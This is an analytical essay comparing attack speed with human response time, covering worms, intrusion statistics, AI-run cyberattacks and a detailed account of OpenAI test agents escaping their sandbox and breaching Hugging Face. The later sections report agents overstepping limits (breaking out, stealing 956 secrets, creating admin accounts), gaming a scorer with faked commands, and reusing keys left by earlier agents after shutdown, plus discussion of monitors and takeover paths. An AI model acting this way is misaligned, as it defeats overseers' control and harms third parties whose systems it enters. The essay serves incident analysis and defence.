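An AI seeking power would be more like the Korean sellers than the programs of 2010, because it would still have the same goal when the pause ended. It could also use the pause to plan. A halt would therefore help only if people used the time to change something, such as cutting off the AI's access. Knight's staff had 45 minutes but no agreed rule for disconnecting the router, so a few extra minutes might not have saved the firm.

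None of these market incidents involved an AI that learned from each failure. The programs repeated an error or reacted to one another, and Sarao, who did adapt, was a person working at human speed. The records are therefore evidence that programs can make attempts quickly and that people respond slowly, but not that later attempts are more likely to succeed.

Exchanges also have an unusual advantage as defenders. Every order for an E-mini goes through one exchange's computers, so a single rule can stop all trading in it at once. Shares were harder to protect in 2010 because they traded on many exchanges with different rules. An AI moving through company networks, bank accounts and rented servers would use far more systems, whose owners have no shared way to stop it.

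Reversing the damage depends on similar control. An exchange has a complete record of its trades and the authority to cancel them, but it usually cancels only the most extreme. Prices do not always recover on their own. Braun and colleagues found that in about a quarter of ultrafast events, the price had almost fully recovered after one more trade, but in around 30% it had recovered less than a fifth of the move even after many more trades. If an AI copies a company's password, the company can change the password, but nobody can take back the information the AI has already read.

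## Fast cyber intrusions and the time defenders have

Nobody can pause the internet the way a stock exchange can pause its own market. Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without human help, have spread across it since at least 1988, when the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet in under 24 hours. Intrusions into a particular company used to be slower because a person had to look around the network and choose each step, but AI agents now do some of that work.

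### Worms that repeat one attempt

The Slammer worm began spreading just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It used a fault in Microsoft's database software and could infect only computers without the fix Microsoft had already released. The number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that rate, one infected computer becomes 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. Growth slowed after roughly three minutes, once the copies had used up much of the network capacity they needed, but Slammer still infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

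*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer study by the same researchers, compares Slammer with Code Red, a 2001 worm whose infections doubled every 37 minutes. Code Red had to wait for each computer it contacted to reply, or for the connection to time out. Slammer fitted into a single small packet, so an infected computer could send a copy and move on to the next address with almost no wait. Each infected computer made about 4,000 attempts a second on average.

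People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every computer it could. They were lucky that little legitimate traffic used the same channel, so blocking it did almost no harm. If the worm had spread through ordinary web traffic, the block might have done more damage than the worm. Slammer had no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of action and led to cancelled flights. The researchers estimate that if it had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify it.

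WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began spreading at about 08:00 UTC on 12 May 2017. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who writes as MalwareTech, was on holiday and went out to lunch. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes how he came home at about 14:30, more than five hours after the worm began spreading, obtained a copy and saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, as he routinely did to track infections. That evening an employee told him, wrongly, that this had set off the encryption. Hutchins then tested the worm again and found that it shut down whenever it could reach the address, which meant he had unknowingly stopped the attack by registering it.

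The switch was probably a mistake by the attackers. Hutchins thinks they meant it to hide the worm from researchers. By his later account, the switch stopped the encryption but not the spread, and WannaCry still circulates. The worm encrypted a few hundred thousand of the estimated 3 to 16 million computers it reached. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that a new version with a different address appeared within three days. Check Point registered that address too, and the new version stopped in the same way.

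Neither worm changed its method after a failed attempt. At its peak, Slammer's copies together made 55 million identical attempts a second, each sent to a randomly chosen address. A computer with Microsoft's fix stayed safe however many it received, so repeat attempts on it were not effective retries. Slammer succeeded by trying the same attempt on a great many targets. A person had to change WannaCry's web address, which took days.

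### How fast automatic containment must act

Slammer left no time for a human response, but an automatic one might have worked. Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly such a response would have to act in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). They modelled a worm like Code Red, which made ten attempts a second from each infected computer. The internet had 4.3 billion possible addresses, and 360,000 of them belonged to vulnerable computers. They counted a defence as fully effective if, in 95 out of 100 outbreaks, it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable computers after 24 hours.

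One defence blocks all traffic from each machine known to carry the worm, and it works if it does so within 20 minutes of infection. Only one address in about 11,900 belongs to a vulnerable computer, so a copy making ten attempts a second needs about 20 minutes to find one. If the defence cuts machines off sooner, each infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. By the same calculation, a Slammer copy needed only about 14 seconds to find a vulnerable computer.

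The other defence recognises the worm's code and blocks it wherever it comes from. The first infection gives defenders enough information to stop all the rest, and they have two hours to respond instead of 20 minutes. But this assumes every copy looks the same. If a worm rewrote itself for each target, defenders would need a new description of it every time and would be back to 20 minutes. An attacker that can vary its attempts therefore shortens the time defenders have, even if it spreads no faster.

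Faster worms leave defenders much less time. Moore and colleagues found that to hold infections to 10% against a worm making 100 attempts a second, defenders had to respond within 18 minutes if they could recognise its code, or within three minutes if they had to block machines one by one. At 1,000 attempts a second, even defenders who could recognise the code had about two minutes.

These figures assume that every network takes part. When only the 100 largest networks in the simulation filtered traffic, covering 99.7% of the routes between networks, a worm making 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable computers within a day. Reacting in under a second made no difference, because the worm spread through the remaining 0.3% of routes. When three-quarters of customer networks filtered traffic instead, even the slower Code Red worm reached more than a quarter of its targets.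 Beyond a certain point, protecting the last few routes helps more than reacting faster on the others.

Fixing the underlying flaw takes far longer than either defence. After the real Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days for most owners to fix their computers, and thousands still had not after six weeks.

### How fast intruders move through a network

A worm infects whatever it can, but an intruder who wants a ransom or a company's secrets usually has to move from the first computer to more valuable ones, adapting to what the network contains. Three companies publish yearly measurements of how long this move takes.

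CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time intruders take to move from the first computer to the next, in the criminal intrusions its analysts observe. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents that the company's response team, Unit 42, handled in over 50 countries. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) summarises the results of more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

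| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time (CrowdStrike) | About 48 minutes in 2024 | 29 minutes in 2025 |
| Fastest breakout time (CrowdStrike) | Not given | 27 seconds |
| Entry to data theft, fastest quarter of intrusions (Unit 42) | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Median time before one criminal group hands access to another (Mandiant) | More than 8 hours in 2022 | 22 seconds in 2025 |
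| Median time an intruder stays undetected (Mandiant) | 11 days in 2024 | 14 days in 2025 |
| The same, for espionage cases (Mandiant) | Not given | 122 days |

The 48-minute figure is calculated from CrowdStrike's statement that breakout became 65% faster in a year. Unit 42's summary gives the 72-minute figure for "the fastest cases", which KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Release Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies as the fastest 25% of incidents from October 2024 to September 2025.

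All three companies sell protection against fast attackers, so they have a reason to publish alarming numbers. CrowdStrike's release, for instance, ends its commentary on breakout times by telling security teams that they must move faster than the adversary. The samples also leave out many failed attacks. Companies called in Unit 42 (2026) only when their own security staff needed help, so attacks that the staff stopped early are missing. Breakout times likewise exclude intruders who never got past the first computer. The figures therefore describe intrusions that went badly for the defender, and are better evidence of what a capable intruder can do than of what a typical attempt achieves.

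The 22-second hand-off shows that an attack can get much faster without anyone thinking faster. One group used to break in and then look for a buyer. Now it often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Like a preset response, the hand-off is prepared in advance, so the second group can start work as soon as it connects.

Intruders have become faster and also harder to find. The time they go undetected rose from 11 to 14 days, which Mandiant attributes mainly to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Spies gain little by hurrying, and doing so could expose them. However, companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier.

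An intruder who moved to another computer every 29 minutes could make about 695 moves in 14 days. This figure is only an illustration, because in most networks the intruder would run out of useful computers to reach, and the time taken to make the first move is little guide to the pace of later ones. But the response window is longer than 14 days, because the company still has to remove the intruder after noticing the intrusion.

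### Attacks run by AI agents

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. It also made mistakes, sometimes inventing login details or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and took about ten days to work out its extent, closing accounts as it identified them.

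The remaining human work limits how much an AI can speed up such a campaign. If the AI's share of the work was also its share of the time, Amdahl's law implies that even an infinitely fast AI could make the campaign only five to ten times as fast as people working alone. Taking people out altogether would remove that limit, though the AI would still have to wait for other computers.

In October 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) described an agent that its makers had designed to carry out a whole attack without human intervention. In November, Google described what it believes is the first attack by hackers in which no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion, although people built the system and started it. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites, according to *Google says Russian-speaking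 hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Google found that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, so a faster attack may also be easier to notice.

Other attacks took longer. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an agent using a DeepSeek model, with its safety limits bypassed, attacked one company for two weeks. A person could also keep up an attack for two weeks, but would have to sleep and would probably spend some of that time on other things.

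Government agencies reported more cases in the last week of November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed attacks with AI agents in Switzerland, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. The Swiss agency says the agents change their methods when defences respond. Italy's response team observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours and adapting within seconds, without human input. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September.

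Five cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the Swiss victims came forward voluntarily. A company that fought off an AI agent might not have recognized it or thought the attack worth reporting. The agencies' accounts establish that attackers now use AI for the adaptive part of an intrusion, which worms could not do, but not how much faster AI is than a skilled person. Google calls the change a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*.

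### Hutchins's case against "machine speed"

Hutchins had criticized that phrase on 3 September 2026, in the MalwareTech essay *Machine Speed is a lie*. He does not dispute that attacks are getting faster, but he denies that generative AI is the cause, that AI is the solution, and that defenders are losing because of speed.

Attackers automated their work decades ago, and a new server on the internet receives hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. Emotet, a program that spread by sending convincing emails from its victims' own accounts, had infected 1.6 million systems by the time police took it down in January 2021. Language models are slow by comparison. One writer says the WannaCry worm could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

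Attackers still work mostly by hand between the first break-in and control of a whole network, but Hutchins doesn't think they need AI to automate this work. The usual routes vary so little between companies that a simple script could follow them. He thinks criminals haven't written one because they already succeed often enough. When they want something better, they buy it as a service from other criminals, which costs less than building it with AI.

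Hutchins bases his argument about timing on CrowdStrike's own graph. It shows average breakout times falling steadily from 2021 to 2025, a decline that began before ChatGPT, the first mass-market language model, came out at the end of November 2022. CrowdStrike also reported that attacks by groups using AI rose 89% in 2025, but Hutchins objects that this doesn't show that AI made intruders faster. He also thinks publicity gives a misleading impression of AI's role in attacks. Security companies spent weeks discussing "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

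Defenders can take days to respond to an intrusion, according to the essay. After software raises an alert, an analyst checks it, the company declares an incident, other departments discuss what to do, and somebody repairs the damage. Security companies offer AI that speeds up the checking, but the repair can still take too long. If it takes 30 minutes and the intruder needs 29 to spread from the first compromised machine to others, the repair would come too late even if AI checked the alert in a thousandth of a second.

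The table illustrates this with a hypothetical company where an alert goes off the moment the intruder enters. Checking the alert takes ten minutes, approval takes an hour and repair takes half an hour.

| What the company changes | Time until the intruder is contained |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 minutes |
| AI checks the alert in 10 seconds | About 90 minutes |
| Managers approve the repair in advance | 40 minutes |
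| Both of these | About 30 minutes |
| Software isolates the computer and locks the account in 5 seconds, and people review it afterwards | 5 seconds |

Only the last change brings the response time below the 29-minute average, and it also brings it below the 27-second record. Hutchins recommends it for alerts that are almost never false, such as those for software that steals stored passwords. Most security products can already do it without generative AI. He argues that a company can always reconnect a computer it isolated by mistake but cannot undo a ransom attack.

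Another reason he is sceptical of AI defenders is that they have more to work out than attackers. An attacking AI mostly has to check whether its last step worked. A defending AI has to work out where the intruder is, what the intruder has taken and whether the repair succeeded, while avoiding false alarms, keeping services running and obeying the law. It also needs time to read the evidence. He estimates that a model working at 30 to 400 tokens a second would take between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to read evidence as long as his essay. OpenAI's fastest service would now take about 11 seconds.

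Prevention comes first in his plan because it doesn't require defenders to react. A company can store passwords where an intruder on the computer can't read them, give every machine a different administrator password, stop office computers from connecting to one another and limit what each account may do. Thinking faster doesn't help an AI get a password it can't read, so prevention brings *p* in the earlier formula close to zero on that route.

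### How well the rebuttal holds up

Hutchins wrote that attackers were not adopting AI on a large scale and that AI-automated attacks were extremely rare. That now looks wrong, because the Swiss, Italian, British and Google accounts all came out within three months. He had promised to be the first to raise the alarm if major AI attacks began, and had conceded that "all bets are going to be off" for AI defenders if attackers adopted capable AI systems at scale.

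Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority to human and systemic failures. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks CrowdStrike saw on flaws with publicly available attack code came within 48 hours of that code's release. In its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) accepts that the trend toward faster attacks began before the most capable AI models, though it expects them to shorten the time further.

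Hutchins's comparison with WannaCry is correct, since a worm is faster than a language model at repeating a step that somebody has already worked out. But the AI replaces the person who decides what to do when that step fails, so it is more useful to compare the AI with that person. A fixed script stops when a network isn't arranged as its author expected, while an agent can look for another way in. A script may be enough against most companies, as Hutchins argues, but not against those with better defences.

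There is little direct evidence on how much time the AI saves. Sivesind (2026), in *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, reports that some simulated AI-assisted attacks reached data theft in 25 minutes, compared with 72 minutes for the fastest quarter of real attacks. That is about three times as fast, which is close to AI agents' general advantage on long computer tasks. The comparison is loose because simulations differ from real intrusions in many ways. If AI agents did cut the average breakout time to a third, it would fall to about ten minutes. With or without that speedup, the invented company would stop the intruder in time if its software isolated the computer in five seconds, but not if it relied on people.

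An AI attacker's persistence may matter more than its speed. In a commentary for SC Media, David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, argues that failed attempts take up a human attacker's time, so people have to give up on unpromising routes. An AI agent can keep going after thousands of failures, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face intrusion. Mytton concludes that defenders need AI working at the same speed, which Hutchins rejects. But Mytton would use it largely to find weaknesses before attackers do, which is another form of prevention, and he agrees that the weaknesses are ordinary.

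The recent attacks support both men on that point. The British agency found that AI agents were getting in through familiar failings, such as default passwords and badly configured systems. Unit 42 found that preventable gaps helped intruders in over 90% of breaches. These gaps have persisted for years despite plenty of advice, so companies' ability to close them is weak evidence that they will.

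Prevention also has to deal with unknown flaws. According to Otto, Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers were using in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Mandiant estimates that attackers in 2025 first used a flaw an average of seven days before the fix came out, so even a company that installed every fix immediately would often have been too late. Hutchins replies that an intruder who gets in this way still faces the other barriers inside a network that the company controls. That is a good reason to build barriers inside the network as well as around it, though an AI that can find one unknown flaw may be able to find another.

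Automatic isolation may become harder to use as companies adopt AI themselves, because a company whose own agents make thousands of quick requests can't block everything that acts faster than a person. CrowdStrike found that AI agents on its customers' networks triggered 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as people did, which makes it harder to tell an attack from normal work. The Italian agency also warns that each step an attacking agent takes can look like ordinary use, and that defenders have to judge by the timing, order and volume of the steps.

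Hutchins expects most attackers who meet good defences to give up and try somebody else. That protects the well-defended company, but an AI trying to get computing power from any source could move on to less well-defended networks, much as the simulated worm got through the 0.3% of routes that nobody filtered. An AI that needed one particular network might keep attacking it.

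## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking an internal OpenAI hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were looking for a way to cheat on the test because many of its tasks were probably impossible.

Records of the case give times for both the agents' steps and the human decisions, often to the minute. OpenAI's technical report covers both within OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from logs, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises that reconstruction. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents worked together.

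### Two timelines

The agents reached the internet through a shared service that supplied them with software packages. All times are in UTC.

| Date | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent tries to reach the internet and fails | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service | Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package service | |
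| 27 June | | After an alert, on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage | |
| 5 July | | Staff find the break-in and take the service offline |
| 6 July | Three attempts to reach outside addresses fail | A rebuilt service comes online at 01:16 |
| 7 July | New test runs start by about 21:00 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again at 00:06 | |
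| 10 July | Agents find working Hugging Face logins | |
| 11 July | Agents extract internal Hugging Face data at 04:38 and run a first command there at 16:07 | |
| 12 July | Agents have administrative access to several groups of servers; most agents stop at about 01:30 | |
| 13 July | The last recorded action is at 14:14 | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
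| 19 July | Other agents regain administrator access to the package service | An alert comes at 12:03, and staff start stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
| 23 July | | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family |

The response window for the first route lasted 58 days, from the failed attempt on 8 May until staff took the package service offline on 5 July. Most of that time passed after somebody at OpenAI noticed odd behaviour, about 18 days in. On 27 June, on-call staff worked out that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network, but they misjudged how much this mattered. Once staff opened a security incident on 5 July, they had a rebuilt service running in less than five and a half hours.

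Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a criticism by Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois. Alabi thinks OpenAI relied on a judgement made at the start of the test, but should have reconsidered whether to continue each time the agents gained a new ability. The agents had gained administrator access the day before the 27 June alert. This rule might have stopped them if staff had known about that break-in, but staff did not find it until 5 July.

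The agents got into Hugging Face on a Saturday. Several of its security tools picked up signs of it, according to noze, but nothing combined the signals or raised their priority during the attack. SANS, a security training organisation, says each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. OpenAI's outage and both its alerts, on 27 June and 19 July, also fell on weekends.

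According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and AI agents then helped with the response by analysing a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days.

OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some logins it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

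Staff started stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July, which is the clearest measurement of how long one human decision took. OpenAI's timeline lists at least seven steps by the agents in that time. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, they solved the challenge the test had set them. Staff deleted the new account, one of 22 such accounts they had to remove, about eight hours after the agents created it.

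OpenAI took longer to shut everything down. It blocked the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but found another version from the same family still running on 29 July.

### From actions to attempts

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. The agents averaged one action every 76 seconds on 10 July, when they were mostly looking around, and one every 11 seconds on 11 July, the day they got in. Actions on 11 July made up 44% of the total.

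An action is a single command or request, such as listing the files in a folder. An attempt is a try at a whole route and usually takes many actions. In the earlier example of the AI that emails employees to ask for a password, looking up a name, checking a job title and sending the message would be three actions within one attempt.

Counting smaller events is an even worse way to estimate the number of attempts. The agents left a program on Hugging Face's computers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. One copy would check 17,280 times a day without trying anything new, which is nearly as many events as Hugging Face recovered from the whole campaign.

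The total of 17,600 is also incomplete. According to a passage from the Hugging Face report, reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the actions come from logs on an outside machine the agents had used, and include only those the company could recover. But some of what it recovered was noise. SANS describes events full of agents' monologues and harmless test code that looked like attack software, and the Cloud Security Alliance lists repeated actions among the typical signs of this kind of attack.

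Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. The clusters average fewer than three actions each, so most are probably only parts of attempts. The figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the number of attempts. The published accounts describe only about 15 distinct routes against Hugging Face, from using exposed logins to joining the company's private network, and these are mostly the routes that worked. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* notes that most of the recovered actions belonged to paths that failed.

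If 5 to 20 routes failed for each one that the accounts describe, the agents made between 90 and 315 distinct attempts. That ratio is a guess. The agents as a group would have started a new attempt about every 65 minutes if they made 100, or every 22 minutes if they made 300, which is still far less often than every 22 seconds.

For effective retries, the best evidence is the few cases in which the reports record both a failure and a later success.

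| What failed | What worked later | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the internet, 8 May | Reaching it, 26 May | 18 days |
| Reaching outside addresses after the rebuild, 6 July | Reaching the internet by a new route, 8 July | 35 hours |
| Gaining administrator access to the rebuilt service, from 9 July | Gaining it, 13 July | Up to 89 hours |
| Asking for access to restricted Hugging Face data, 10 July | Extracting internal data, 11 July | Under 19 hours |
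| Extracting data but not running commands, 11 July at 04:38 | Running a command, 11 July at 16:07 | 11.5 hours |
| Opening a copied disk at OpenAI, 19 July at 16:35 | A second try at the same thing | Minutes |

Most of these gaps are hours or days long, even though hundreds of agents were working for much of the time. The agents could run another command quickly but were slow to find a route that worked. The table overrepresents slow cases because the reports concentrate on major steps and leave out many small failures that an agent may have got round at once. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quoted in Willison (2026), Hugging Face's engineers thought that AI agents greatly increase "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". The last row fits that description, and the others fit it less well.

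### A fix that bought about a day

When OpenAI rebuilt the package service, its staff removed the shared login, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and erased the agents' messages. The new service kept agents off the internet for just under 47 hours, but OpenAI had paused many of its evaluations for part of that time. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July and agents reached the internet again just after midnight, so the fix held for about a day of testing at most. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started only three hours before agents got back online.

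The fix closed the route that staff knew about, but OpenAI then resumed the tests with the same model, giving it a chance to find another route. The response suited a situation that had already passed, as Boyd's followers would predict. OpenAI admits that the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped how much the agents' messages mattered.

The model had also learned from the earlier episode. According to Willison, OpenAI had started training it on 11 June, when it could still read messages left by earlier models. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round missing tools, and that this became more common during one training run. Erasing the messages in July did not undo that training. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls this "a feedback loop of misaligned behaviors".

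Agents also passed on lessons directly. The agent that started the main message board on 8 July was trying to solve a task it had concluded was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent later coordinated hundreds of others. During its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

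On 19 July, agents using a different model in a separate test found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* also describes. They used these to regain administrator access without finding a new way in. Hugging Face had shut out the earlier agents six days before, but OpenAI had not yet discovered what those agents had left in its own systems.

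These agents could share results on a board while they worked, so one agent's failure could improve the next attempt by any of the others. This affects how one should count parallel attempts. On 11 July, the agents posted logins extracted from Hugging Face on the board within 26 minutes of first getting internal data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack, and the share of board members taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

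An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see how the scoring worked and try again. It could learn this only from other agents. Several agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had finished, even though this put their own results at some risk and could not benefit them.

### Many agents, or fast ones

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds over 108 hours. One person could enter commands at that rate, but not for 108 hours. The average is a poor measure of how fast a single agent works, because the actions were spread over about 700 agents, or about 25 each. The agents did more work than this figure suggests, because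 Hugging Face's count leaves out a great deal of their activity.

Individual agents and single steps were not especially fast. The agent that founded the board asked other agents for help seven hours after discovering that it could write to the package service. The agents confirmed access to further machines within 111 minutes of running their first command at Hugging Face. CrowdStrike reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. The comparison is rough, because these agents were using newly discovered flaws and criminals often follow a familiar routine, but it shows no sign of superhuman speed.

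The agents went from running code on one machine to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, the decisive step came at 22:43 on 11 July, six and a half hours after the first command, when the agents used a stolen login that had far too many permissions because of an old set-up mistake. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that one human expert would need about 20 hours to take over its simulated company network, so hundreds of agents working at once were faster than that, but not 100 times faster. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI's speakers credited the agents' "concurrency and parallelism" for their rapid movement through its systems.

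Clark (2026) is more worried, and argues in *Import AI 471* that AI systems coordinate better than people and move much faster. The evidence on coordination is mixed. The agents invented mailboxes, ways to veto one another's plans and a system of digital signatures. But one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. Even so, a few hundred people who had never met would struggle to organise themselves this well in three days.

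Persistence seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. In the institute's tests of repeated submissions, models often kept giving much the same answer. OpenAI had trained the main model in this case to keep going, and it rarely gave up on a task. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents that kept looking for other routes were mostly those that probably couldn't solve their tasks legitimately.

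The agents also spent most of this effort trying to get past a check that OpenAI was not running. Within hours of starting the board, agents had found a way to produce the expected answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and assumed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have had a perfect score just by submitting the answers. The agents took thousands more actions without testing their assumption, so they did not correct the mistake.

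The attack began to weaken before anyone responded. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. The cause is unexplained, though the investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face cut off the rest a day and a half later. Nobody knows how much further the full group would have got in that time.

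### Whether people could have kept up

A comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that all this happened "far too fast for a human-driven response". That is true of parts of the case. Nobody could have read 17,000 log entries as the agents produced them, and on 19 July the agents got a lot done while staff investigated a single alert.

Over the case as a whole, people had time to respond. Three weeks passed between the 27 June alert and the one on 19 July, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point. Hugging Face had about two and a half days after it first lost internal data. Even in the 13 hours of 11 and 12 July, an on-call engineer could have disconnected some servers if an alarm had woken them. Some preset responses worked at machine speed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls refused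 84 operations aimed at its stores of passwords and keys, although the agents still obtained one item containing 136 keys.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. That hour allows about 160 actions at one every 22 seconds, but only one to three distinct attempts at the estimated pace. The company estimates that its new monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The decision to pause still depends on judgement, and on 27 June staff reviewed a real alert and decided that the run could continue.

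### Limits of the independent investigation

The METR and Redwood researchers' report, based on their six days at OpenAI, is the best evidence on the agents' behaviour, but it barely covers the human decisions. OpenAI chose the period it covers, 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed with the company to leave out questions about its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The account of what staff noticed and decided therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

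The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked while testing ways to mislead the scorer. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could have missed better ones.

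The AI agents that did most of the reading also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught those errors but expect that others remain. The broad counts are probably sound because they come from the message records, but accounts of what particular agents intended deserve more caution.

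### What commentators concluded

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with a typical case of cheating six months earlier, in which one agent altered a test file. Cotra expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

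The percentage is an impression, and nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. But the path Cotra describes needs few fast retries, because agents have time for even slow attempts if nobody notices them. The case somewhat supports this, since OpenAI overlooked keys that its agents had left behind. It also provides some evidence against it, because these agents crashed the service they depended on and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra answers that they were trying to fool an automated scorer and might have hidden better if they had been trying to fool people.

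Others blame OpenAI. Recorded Future calls the incident mainly a failure to monitor and contain the agents. It says they used mostly familiar techniques, but accepts that choosing and combining them without human help was new. Lawfare objects that OpenAI's first disclosure did not present the events as negligence or as the result of a badly configured test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident", which means a failure that is hard to avoid in a complex, tightly connected system. In an article published by VUB, a university in Brussels, the mathematician Ann Dooms criticises talk of "AI civilisations" for making the software's behaviour sound too human.

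These criticisms mainly explain why the agents had so much time. A stricter company would have stopped the run in June. But poor monitoring does not explain why the agents needed a day or less to find a new way out after OpenAI restarted the tests.

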